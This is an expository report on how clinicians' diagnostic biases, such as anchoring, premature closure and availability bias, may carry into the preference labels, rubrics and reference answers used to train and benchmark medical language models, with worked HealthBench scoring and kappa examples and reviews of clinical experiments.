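# Systematic clinician reasoning errors in expert feedback used to train medical language models

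## How clinicians' judgments train and test medical language models

A medical language model is a large language model that answers health questions from patients or clinicians. Some are built for medicine, and others are general chatbots that people also use for this purpose. Developers use clinicians' opinions of good and bad answers to steer the model during training and to decide which answers count as right during testing. In this report, reviewers are the clinicians who label, rank or score model answers, or who write the criteria for scoring them.

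More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company's network of just over 260 physicians had by then reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, an average of about 2,700 each. If many of those physicians tend to make the same error in judgment, their feedback could spread it to the advice that a very large number of people receive.

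Researchers have named several such habits in diagnosis. Anchoring means giving an early piece of information too much weight and adjusting too little to what comes later. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before weighing the available evidence, and then no longer considering alternatives. Availability bias means judging a diagnosis more likely because it comes to mind easily, for example after a recent similar case. Researchers have studied these errors mostly in clinicians making diagnoses. Hardly any studies have traced one from a reviewer's label into a trained model, so anyone arguing that models inherit these errors has to combine evidence about clinicians with separate evidence about labels and models.

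### Four forms of feedback

The most direct form of clinician feedback is a written answer. The clinician reads a patient's question or a whole conversation and writes the reply the model should give. Developers can use these answers for fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, or as a human baseline. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, used them indirectly for fine-tuning. They gave GPT-5.1 a clinician's ideal answer along with the question, the scoring criteria and a model's draft, and had it write three new answers to each of 3,000 questions. A small model trained on the resulting 9,000 answers improved from 41.3% to about 52% on those questions, with no sustained gain on 2,000 held-out questions. An error in one clinician's answer could have affected three training examples, though they did not measure this. For a human baseline, OpenAI had physicians write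 replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher, so the comparison also depends on physicians' opinions.

For a preference label, the reviewer reads two model answers to the same question, usually without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. Often the dataset records only the choice, not the reasons. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians on MOOVE, a platform where clinicians also score both answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a reviewer would rate an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Researchers also use preference labels to test models. In *Clinical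 Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, 2025), doctors compared blinded answers on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. They preferred answers from a small medical model, made by Kocaman's employer, 45% to 92% more often than answers from GPT-4o.

A rubric lists separate criteria for judging an answer, such as whether the answer recommends emergency care early on. The reviewer sees the question, sometimes with sample answers, and writes or edits the criteria. The dataset stores the wording of each criterion and often a point value. Rubrics are attractive for testing and, more recently, for training because the same rubric can be used to score thousands of answers that its author never read.

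Some rubrics are made with much more care than others. Lyu and colleagues had three physicians choose between the answers in each of 7,034 pairs and took the majority's choice. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria from the question, both answers and that choice, so a mistaken majority would also have shaped the draft. One physician then revised the draft and a second audited it. The physicians worked 632 hours in total, a little over five minutes per example. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, and reports that each case took 8 to 16 physician-hours to write and 2 to 4 more to review.

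The fourth form, the reference answer, is the answer a benchmark or training set treats as correct. In an exam-style test, it is the letter in the answer key. For open questions, the reviewer studies the case, often with findings the model never receives, and records the answer. A model grader (a language model that scores answers in place of a clinician) can then compare new answers with it. *InclusionMed* (2026) does this with 312 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The tested model receives the presentation without the final diagnosis or the pathology findings, and GPT-6.1 Sol checks its diagnosis against the published one.

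Reference answers differ in the evidence that supports them. A final diagnosis in a published hospital case can rest on a tissue sample, while some other reference answers rest only on opinion. For example, for 355 examples in a test of ChatGPT for Clinicians, the citations counted as correct were those that three independent physicians had specified, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by TechTarget.

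### HealthBench, from conversation to score

HealthBench uses rubrics and a model grader on a large scale. Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published it in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message that the model under test must answer. HealthBench drew on 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a benchmark collection that includes it.

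Most of the conversations are synthetic. Physicians listed types of situation, and a language model pipeline turned these into dialogues. Others came from physicians' red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers) and from a Google collection of common health searches. Physicians wrote the criteria after the conversations were filtered for relevance, realism and self-consistency. Zheng and colleagues count 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and most apply to only one conversation. A set of 34 "consensus criteria", validated by several physicians, recurs across 3,671 conversations and covers critical behaviour such as emergency referral.

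Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The score of an answer is:

score = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points available

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through an example with an assistant that their company, Synduct, makes. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that will not stop, and that blood pressure is falling despite replacement of the missing clotting factor. The rubric has four criteria:

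- tells the user to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences (+10)
- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7)
- gives a specific dose for the clotting factor (+8)

The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25 points, or −0.12. The same answer with a call for help at the start would have scored 17 points, or 0.68. This one clinical judgment moves the score by 0.80 because it counts twice, adding 10 points when the call is present and subtracting 10 when it is missing. Few clinicians would dispute this judgment, but a mistaken one would affect the score in the same way.

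Accounts differ on what happens to negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each one to zero before averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), following what it describes as the official protocol, leaves individual scores negative and limits only the average to between 0 and 1. For the haemophilia answer and another of Synduct's examples, which scored 0.5, the first method gives an average of 0.25 and the second gives 0.19.

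GPT-4.1, not a physician, applies the criteria to new answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's grader prompt and settings to score 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. GPT-4.1 received each of the 41,180 criteria in a separate request and judged whether the overview met it.

OpenAI compared this grader with physicians before relying on it, using 60,896 grades from 186 of the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, though both levels of agreement were far from perfect. The comparison covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so it gives no direct evidence of how well the grader handles criteria written for a single conversation, which made up 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria in the study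 of AI Overviews.

The choice of grader also affects scores. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that builds open clinical models, used Gemma-4-31B instead of GPT-4.1 to grade answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. It reports scores 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's own on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on a subset of 1,000 hard conversations, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria.

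Developers who want a better grader need physicians' scores to test it against, and few physicians have supplied them. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) pooled seven earlier studies into a public test set for graders, with 9,217 scores from 11 physicians. A grader chosen because it matches those scores would also match any errors the 11 physicians share.

The sharpest criticism of HealthBench comes from *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark with criteria generated from clinical guidelines. The paper objects that physicians wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale, and that nothing formally ties a criterion to the medical evidence. This is a fair description of how physicians made the rubrics, but it does not show that the criteria are wrong.

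In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench with 525 cases drawn from the kinds of questions clinicians ask. Physicians wrote both the conversations and the rubrics, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* mentions several stages of adjudication, a procedure in which reviewers who disagree discuss the case or a further reviewer decides it. The newer test depends on physicians' judgment at more points than the original did. By November 2026 *InclusionMed* had dropped the original from its index, because scores on it no longer separated current models well, and kept the successor.

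### Random error and shared error

Pooling several reviewers' labels removes some mistakes but not others. It reduces random error, which differs from reviewer to reviewer and tends to cancel. Suppose physicians mark answers about chest pain as safe or unsafe, and each physician is wrong about 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three physicians is wrong about 10.4% of the answers, and a majority vote of five is wrong about 5.8%.

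Now suppose that one case in five opens with the words "known anxiety disorder", and that the phrase leads every physician to accept anxiety as the cause and mark the answer wrongly. Each physician is still wrong 20% of the time, but so is the majority vote of five physicians, or of five hundred. This is called shared error, because the reviewers err in the same direction, and pooling their judgments does not reduce it. Real panels presumably fall somewhere between these two examples, and a single reviewer's error rate does not show where.

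In training, collecting more labels can reduce the effect of random error but not of errors that clinicians share. When the error is shared, more labels only make the wrong answer look better supported, and a model that fits them closely should be expected to reproduce it.

### What kappa measures

Developers seldom know the true answer, so they tend to check labels by asking how often reviewers agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

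kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's consensus criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.15 ÷ 0.35 = 0.43, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

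The chance figure comes from how often each reviewer uses each label. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians read the same 20 traces of fetal heart rate. One calls 30% of them abnormal, the other calls 45% abnormal, and they agree on 17. If each had labelled at random at those rates, both would have said "abnormal" 13.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.45) and "normal" 38.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.55). Chance agreement is therefore 52%, and kappa is 0.69.

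Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every case gets the same label. Two reviewers who each call 95% of answers safe would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so if they actually agree 92% of the time, kappa is only 0.16. For this reason, Vanbelle and colleagues want researchers to report how often each rater gives a positive result, and they advise against using standard tables to translate kappa into words such as "moderate" or "substantial".

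Agreement between clinicians does not show that they are right. The obstetricians' results record how two people read 20 traces, but not how the babies fared. In the chest-pain example, the physicians with independent errors agree with one another only 68% of the time (kappa 0.36), yet the majority view among five of them is right on 94% of the answers. The physicians misled by the word "anxiety" agree on every answer (kappa 1) but misjudge a fifth of the cases.

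## Anchoring and premature closure in diagnosis

The physicians who misread "known anxiety disorder" were hypothetical. Evidence on whether real clinicians share such errors comes from hospital records and experiments with written cases. Most of it concerns anchoring, premature closure and confirmation bias (seeking or favouring evidence that supports the diagnosis one already holds).

These errors are easier to tell apart against a picture of diagnosis without them. For two competing diagnoses, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives) is:

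odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio of the finding

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is under one diagnosis than under another. Suppose heart failure and lung disease look equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A finding three times as common in heart failure moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of heart failure, a probability of 75%. The likelihood ratio of the next finding then multiplies those odds.

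*Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines anchoring as a final estimate that stays too close to its starting value. Confirmation bias affects the evidence that goes into the estimate. A clinician who already favours heart failure orders tests that could support it, or reads an ambiguous finding as support. In premature closure, the clinician stops updating the estimate, so findings that arrive later don't change it.

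### One patient, three errors

*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a case that contains all three. The woman came to an emergency department with two months of worsening breathlessness, a dry cough and recent weight loss. A blood marker that rises in heart failure was high, and a trainee radiologist thought the chest X-ray showed congested blood vessels in the lungs. The emergency resident ordered a diuretic and handed her over to the night team as a case of worsening heart failure.

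The night resident, who had six other admissions, passed the heart failure diagnosis on to the team. The team anchored on it, keeping it for two days while the patient's cough and breathlessness persisted. They also showed confirmation bias by relying on the blood marker and the X-ray and paying little attention to her weight loss, which did not fit. On the third day, two junior residents suggested a lung disease instead. The attending physician dismissed the idea, remarking that heart failure is a clinical diagnosis, and the residents did not raise it again. This was premature closure, because the attending physician would no longer consider an alternative even though evidence for one had arrived.

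On the fourth day, old medication lists showed that she had been receiving infliximab, a drug that suppresses the immune system. A heart scan was normal, but a CT scan showed countless tiny nodules in her lungs. Doctors then found a large pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking the arteries of the lungs. She died about two weeks later, and the autopsy revealed miliary tuberculosis, a form that spreads through the body.

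The case is a good illustration but weak evidence, because Mull and her co-authors knew the outcome when they named the errors, and they also blame the hospital's systems. The heart scan, ordered on the first day, was lost in a cardiologist's reading queue, and nobody promptly found an interpreter for the patient, who spoke only Spanish. The labels also overlap. Their example of anchoring is a problem list that names heart failure, offers no alternatives and cites two test results as confirmation. It could equally illustrate either of the other errors. A teaching guide from Monash University, *The idioms guide to cognitive bias in diagnosis*, lists anchoring under confirmation bias.

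Larger collections of cases have the same weakness. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, examined 100 diagnostic errors and found that premature closure was the most common single cause. Cognitive errors contributed to 74% of the cases and system failures to 65%. But the study included only errors, and a clinician who misses a diagnosis has nearly always stopped looking for it at some point. The study therefore cannot show how often clinicians stop at the same point and are right.

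### Telling anchoring from confirmation bias

Experiments can do better, because the researcher decides what each clinician reads. But Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that much of this work, which uses short written cases (vignettes), still confuses the two biases. Their main example is a Spanish experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, in which physicians' diagnoses moved towards a serious disease that the patient had suggested. Martínez and Martínez accept the result but doubt that it should be called anchoring. In the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's original account, an anchor can be an irrelevant number. A patient's suggestion names a disease, so it may instead lead the physician to look for evidence of that disease. The experimenters also did not record what the physicians suspected beforehand,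 so they could not tell what the suggestion had changed.

Martínez and Martínez propose a design with five groups. Two groups would receive a cue with no medical content, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and two would receive a suggested diagnosis. In each pair, one group would write down its own hypotheses before the cue and the other after it. The fifth group would receive no cue and serve as the baseline. They also propose recording which tests physicians request. A physician who mainly requests tests that could support the suggested diagnosis, and neglects those that could rule out alternatives, is showing confirmation bias.

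Older experiments already cover parts of this plan. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, used a nearly neutral anchor. Before reading about a young woman who might have an overactive thyroid, residents rated their agreement with a statement about how common the disease is in such patients. One version put the figure above 95% and the other below 0.000001%, neither of which is believable. Even so, across this case and a similar one, the 55 residents put the odds of the target diagnosis about twice as high after the statement that favoured it (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.81). They had only 90 seconds for each estimate, and the lower end of the interval is close to no effect.

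Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, isolated how physicians interpret evidence. In one of their cases, detailed in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016), a breathless patient has either heart failure or chronic lung disease. The first three clues favour one diagnosis, and the later clues support both equally. A control group of 36 physicians had rated the same clues in random order, without a patient case, so the researchers knew how physicians would rate them if they didn't already favour a diagnosis.

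Kostopoulou and colleagues gave 102 physicians cases containing neutral clues, which the physicians rated as favouring whichever diagnosis they already leaned towards. Ratings shifted by an average of 1.78 points on a 21-point scale among those with up to ten years in practice, and by 1.04 among the more experienced. In one case, the researchers then added clues that contradicted the opening ones. Of the physicians who had leaned towards the diagnosis the opening clues suggested, 56% stayed with it. These results show confirmation bias in how physicians interpret evidence. The experiment could not measure bias in what evidence they look for, because they could not choose the clues.

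In one experiment, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022, *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*) asked 248 family physicians to make a first diagnosis and rate their certainty from 0 to 10. The physicians could then request up to seven more items of information, all of little diagnostic value. With each extra point of certainty, they requested about 8% fewer items, rated them half a point more supportive of the diagnosis, and had about a third lower odds of changing it. Biased reading and early stopping therefore occurred together, although the researchers did not control how certain anyone felt, and some physicians may have had good reason to be sure. A list of 12 possible diagnoses, meant to widen their thinking, did not clearly lead physicians to request more information. Those who saw it rated the uninformative items as slightly more supportive, perhaps because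 most of them found their own diagnosis on the list.

### A triage note and delayed diagnoses

All of these physicians knew they were in a study. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) instead analyzes 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had a heart failure diagnosis and came in short of breath. Before the physician saw them, a triage nurse typed a reason for the visit, usually something like "shortness of breath". In 4.1% of visits, the note also named heart failure.

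Breathlessness in a patient with heart failure may well come from the heart, but a pulmonary embolism can also cause it. Ly and colleagues examined whether physicians tested less for an embolism when the note mentioned heart failure. They compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for factors including age, recent surgery, cancer, earlier clots, heart rate, oxygen level and the severity of the heart failure.

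| Adjusted result | Heart failure named | Not named | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Minutes until that test, among those tested | 90.4 | 74.9 | +15.5 (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
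| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days, including in the emergency department | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

The case for anchoring depends on the last two rows. When nurses named heart failure, physicians found fewer embolisms in the emergency department, but the figure for the following month was not lower. These patients seem to have had embolisms about as often as everyone else and to have waited longer for a diagnosis. If nurses had named heart failure mainly in patients who were unlikely to have an embolism, physicians would have been right to test them less, and both figures should have been lower.

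Physicians found 2 of 43 embolisms during the emergency visit when the note named heart failure, and 231 of 1,081 (21%) when it did not. At the higher rate, they would have found about nine of the 43. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because physicians found only two embolisms in the first group.

Ly and colleagues assume that an embolism missed in the emergency department keeps causing breathlessness until someone diagnoses it. The 30-day figure could also include clots that formed after the visit. Patients whose note named heart failure had been in hospital for it nearly twice as often in the previous year, so they may have been more likely to be admitted and to develop a new clot in hospital. These new clots would make the two groups' risk of embolism at the time of the visit look more similar than it was.

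Ly and colleagues offer other explanations. Patients who believed their heart failure was flaring up may have told both the nurse and the physician, so the physician may have been responding to the patient rather than the note. Nurses may have known that a patient had repeated flare-ups. Physicians may have seen signs that the records lack, such as swelling in both legs. Of the patients whose note mentioned heart failure, 13.7% had a fast heart rate, compared with 21.2% of the rest, and fewer also had low oxygen. A matched comparison, which made the groups more alike, gave similar but less precise results.

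A real difference in risk may not explain the whole gap in testing. The confidence interval for the 30-day figure allows for a risk up to about a fifth lower in the patients whose note named heart failure, but physicians tested them about a third less often. This makes it harder to argue that physicians had simply judged the risk correctly, although it does not rule that out, because they need not test in strict proportion to risk.

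It is less clear that the error was anchoring. Physicians ordered more tests that could support a diagnosis of heart failure and fewer that could reveal an embolism, a pattern Martínez and Martínez would count as confirmation bias. The records show what physicians ordered, but not whether they had considered an embolism and rejected it.

For training labels, the direction of an error matters more than its name. Ly and colleagues found that physicians across 104 facilities tested less on average when the note named heart failure. If reviewers respond to such notes in the same way, their labels will err in the same direction. This is an inference, because the study covered emergency care for one diagnosis in one largely male group of patients.

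### Misleading details, early and late

Researchers have to control the order of the findings to see at what point in reading a case an error begins. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 12 vignettes to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Internists had based the vignettes on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each vignette had one version with a misleading detail at the start, one with it at the end, and one without it. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the misleading detail was a past operation for prostate cancer, which could lead a student to diagnose a recurrence. Each student read four vignettes in each version and saw no case twice.

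The history, the examination and the laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software timed each one. Two experts scored each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0).

| | No misleading detail | Detail at the end | Detail at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for accuracy | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Proportion of answers giving the diagnosis the detail suggested | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
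| Reading time, seconds per word | 0.490 | 0.463 | 0.436 |

When the detail came at the start, the students gave the diagnosis it suggested about three times as often as the correct one, so the most common answer would tend to be wrong.

The reading times were the new evidence. Students read 11% faster than on the plain cases when the detail came at the start, as expected from premature closure. Being torn between two diagnoses should have slowed them down. When the detail came at the end, their reading time did not differ significantly from that for the plain cases. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that only an early detail shortens reading, but they compared each version with the plain cases and report no direct test of early against late. They also concede that the faster reading could reflect confirmation bias, with students skimming the rest of the case only to check their first idea.

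The students scored only 0.27 without any misleading detail, so many were probably guessing. Al Essa and colleagues also told them to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as quickly as possible, and added that "the first impression is often correct". This comes close to asking for premature closure, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have enlarged the effect.

Qualified doctors behave somewhat differently. *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014) reports an earlier experiment of the same type, in which 72 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam diagnosed simple and complex cases. A misleading detail at the start of a complex case more than halved the proportion of correct diagnoses, from 0.43 to 0.18. When the detail came near the end, the proportion was 0.36, which was not significantly different from the proportion without it.

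Residents do not seem to rush, either. In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) tested 68 residents on cases with and without an early misleading detail. Residents spent more time on the cases with the detail and were less confident in their answers. They may have spent some of the extra time reading the added detail, but the result is still the opposite of the students'. Residents who knew more about how to distinguish the diseases were misled less often and took no longer. This finding bears on a wider dispute about whether bias or missing knowledge causes such errors.

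So a doctor can be anchored without closing early. The residents apparently noticed that something was wrong and thought for longer, but in many cases still settled on the diagnosis that the detail suggested. Time spent is also a poor guide to confirmation bias. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026), a simulation study, associated this bias with long but narrow evaluation of a single hypothesis. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a case may therefore still make any of these errors.

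### Norman's Bayesian objection

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment with students, questions whether the students made a reasoning error at all. The researchers knew the detail was misleading, but to the students it was just another finding, and a perfect Bayesian reasoner would also have considered the diagnosis it suggested more likely.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the other findings in the cirrhosis case favour cirrhosis over recurrent cancer by 3 to 1, and a history of prostate cancer multiplies the odds of recurrent cancer by 6. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of cancer. A reasoner who made no mistake would name cancer, and the experts would mark the answer wrong. Norman adds that an AI simulation of Bayesian diagnosis confirmed his argument, but he gives no figures and tried only this case.

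The objection explains a good deal, because it predicts that accuracy will fall whenever the detail appears and that the suggested diagnosis will come up about as often whether the detail is early or late, as it did (0.33 and 0.30). It also points to a limit of such experiments. In ordinary practice, a history of cancer is often a good reason to suspect cancer, but the researchers chose details that lead to the wrong diagnosis, so anyone who responds sensibly to them scores worse.

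Norman's account cannot explain an effect of order. Multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result, so an ideal Bayesian's final belief does not depend on which evidence came first, as *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* also notes. Norman admits that the difference between early and late details does not fit his account, but calls it small. This is fair for the students, because their scores of 0.11 and 0.17 did not differ significantly. It is much less convincing for the Rotterdam residents, whose accuracy was 0.18 with an early detail and 0.36 with a late one (p < 0.001).

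The students' faster reading is harder to judge. Norman's imagined reasoner uses all the data, but a real reader has to decide when to stop. Someone who already has strong evidence gains less from the next paragraph, so stopping early can be sensible, especially under instructions to hurry. Closure is premature only if the reader stops sooner than the evidence justifies, which we cannot tell from reading time.

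Two of the earlier experiments are harder to reconcile with Norman's argument. A clue that fits heart failure and lung disease equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever the physician already believes. Yet physicians in the study by Kostopoulou and colleagues read such clues as favouring the diagnosis they leaned towards. Phang and colleagues, besides using unbelievable prevalence figures, added findings that are typical of a disease but useless for diagnosing it, such as obesity in suspected Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder. Residents then put the odds of the disease almost three times as high (odds ratio 2.83).

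The triage study falls somewhere in between. The nurse's note carried no detectable information about embolism, so physicians who knew this would have had no reason to test less because of it. But it took data from 108,019 visits to find that out, so a physician who took the note as a clue may have made a reasonable guess that happened to be wrong.

A wrong label can come from anchoring or from sound reasoning about misleading evidence, and the two affect a trained model differently. When clinicians weigh misleading evidence correctly, their label is wrong for the patient but still a fair guess for most patients with the same findings, so a model trained on many ordinary cases would learn something roughly right. If they give a detail too much weight because it came first, their labels will be wrong more often than the evidence warrants, and in the same direction. Developers could check for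 anchoring by showing half of their reviewers the same findings in a different order, without telling any reviewer what later happened to the patient.

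## Availability bias, and whether bias or missing knowledge causes the errors

Availability bias starts with a disease the clinician has recently encountered elsewhere, rather than with something in the patient's own record, as anchoring and premature closure do. Researchers can therefore study it by changing only what the clinician sees before a case, without altering the case itself. This weakens Norman's objection to the experiments with misleading details, because one patient's illness is rarely evidence about the next patient's.

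### Recent patients and recent reading

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and colleagues tested for availability bias in 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second. In the first phase, the residents judged the diagnoses suggested for six cases. In the second, they diagnosed eight new cases on first impressions. Four of these resembled a case from the first phase but had a different diagnosis. In the third, the residents reviewed the findings of those four cases in a structured way and diagnosed them again.

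| Average score out of 4 | Cases unlike the earlier ones | Cases resembling the earlier ones | The same look-alike cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-year residents | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |
| First-year residents | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |

The second-year residents did worse on the look-alike cases (p = 0.03) and gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often as they otherwise would have, but the first-year residents did better on them (p = 0.046). Across both groups, the average scores for the two types of case were almost identical, at 1.81 and 1.79, so the evidence for availability bias comes from the 18 second-year residents.

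According to Health Imaging, the researchers' explanation is that doctors rely more on quick recognition as they gain experience, so physicians with years of practice may be even more susceptible. That could explain why the first-year residents did not show the bias, but not why a similar case helped them. Reflection improved both groups' scores (p = 0.006), but this was also their second attempt at the same cases. Removing the bias cannot explain all of the improvement, because the first-year residents improved without having shown any bias.

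Reading about a disease can have the same effect as seeing a patient with it. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they diagnosed eight cases. Two of the cases superficially resembled the disease they had read about, and two resembled the other disease. The residents scored 0.56 out of 1 on the first pair and 0.70 on the second (p = 0.016). They wrongly named a disease about twice as often when they had read its entry. After structured reflection, their score on the first pair rose to 0.71.

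The effect does not always appear. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), including Mamede, used the 2010 method on 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States. Residents did not give the earlier diagnosis significantly more often after seeing a similar case. Staal and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that their cases had so many possible causes that residents stopped to think.

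Hospital records show a small effect of availability bias in real practice. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) covers 7,370 physicians and 416,720 visits for shortness of breath at US Veterans Affairs hospitals. On average, physicians tested 9.0% of these patients for pulmonary embolism. In the ten days after a physician diagnosed an embolism, that physician's testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.34). It did not rise after a diagnosis of collapsed lung, and physicians who had just seen an embolism did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays. The change therefore seems specific to the disease they had seen.

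Ly found no significant rise in any later ten-day period and concluded that the effect does not persist. But over the 60 days after the diagnosis, testing was 0.87 points higher than in the 60 days before it. A rise of 1.4 points lasting only ten days would account for about a quarter of that increase. The effect may therefore have faded gradually, although the two estimates use different baselines.

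The increase in testing was not necessarily a mistake. The physicians may have started to test too much, or they may have been testing too little until a recent case reminded them of embolism. Ly could not distinguish these explanations by comparing how often tests found an embolism before and after that case, because the period before it contains no diagnosed embolism by definition. The triage-note study, which uses records from the same hospital system, makes earlier undertesting plausible for some patients.

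If physicians each remember a different recent patient, they will lean towards different diseases, and pooling their training labels should remove much of that error. But news of an outbreak could reach every reviewer in the same week and push them all towards one disease, which pooling would not correct. The Wikipedia experiment makes this kind of shared error plausible.

### Counting biases after the event

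Researchers disagree about why a recent case misleads some doctors and not others. Many blame the way clinicians reason. They think clinicians reach a diagnosis by quick intuition and fail to check it with slower analysis, and that doctors can learn to notice this risk and correct for it. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency medicine residents, attributes medical errors largely to how doctors think and not to lack of knowledge.

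Norman, Schmidt and, in later work, Mamede put more weight on knowledge. They argue that a clinician who knows which findings separate two similar diseases can resist a misleading suggestion. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and Wyer, 2024) presents evidence against blaming errors on quick thinking alone. In their report on premature closure, Al Essa and colleagues also point to lack of knowledge as a reason clinicians are susceptible to bias.

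Much of the evidence that reasoning habits cause diagnostic errors comes from reviews of past errors. Graber, Franklin and Gordon attributed only about 3% of their 100 diagnostic errors to a lack of knowledge. But reviewers can rarely tell whether a reasoning habit or missing knowledge caused an error. In one type of error they describe, a doctor diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient whose high white cell count is stable and caused by a bone marrow disorder. They class this as giving a finding too much weight, though the doctor may not have known that the disorder can cause a stable, high count.

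Estimates of how common each bias is vary too widely to support firm conclusions. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies covering 6,810 physicians and rated 12 of the studies as low quality. In the three studies that examined the most biases, the frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%, and the frequency of availability bias ranged from 7.8% to 75.6%.

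Those three studies counted different things. One observed anaesthetists handling simulated emergencies, and another examined how pathologists read skin samples. In the third, 41 residents on a course about bias wrote about their own experiences of bias and diagnostic error. The two highest figures are exactly 36 and 31 out of 41, so they almost certainly come from those accounts. Residents asked to write about bias will report a lot of it, so these figures are weak evidence of how often bias affects an ordinary diagnosis.

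How often a study finds bias or missing knowledge also depends on the categories it uses. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* applied a long list of biases to 30 emergency cases and found 168 instances, between five and six per case. Anchoring appeared in 16 cases and availability bias in seven. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents analysed their own cases and named an average of 3.7 biases in each, but 11 of them (46%) also named a gap in knowledge, compared with the 3% in the study by Graber and his co-authors.

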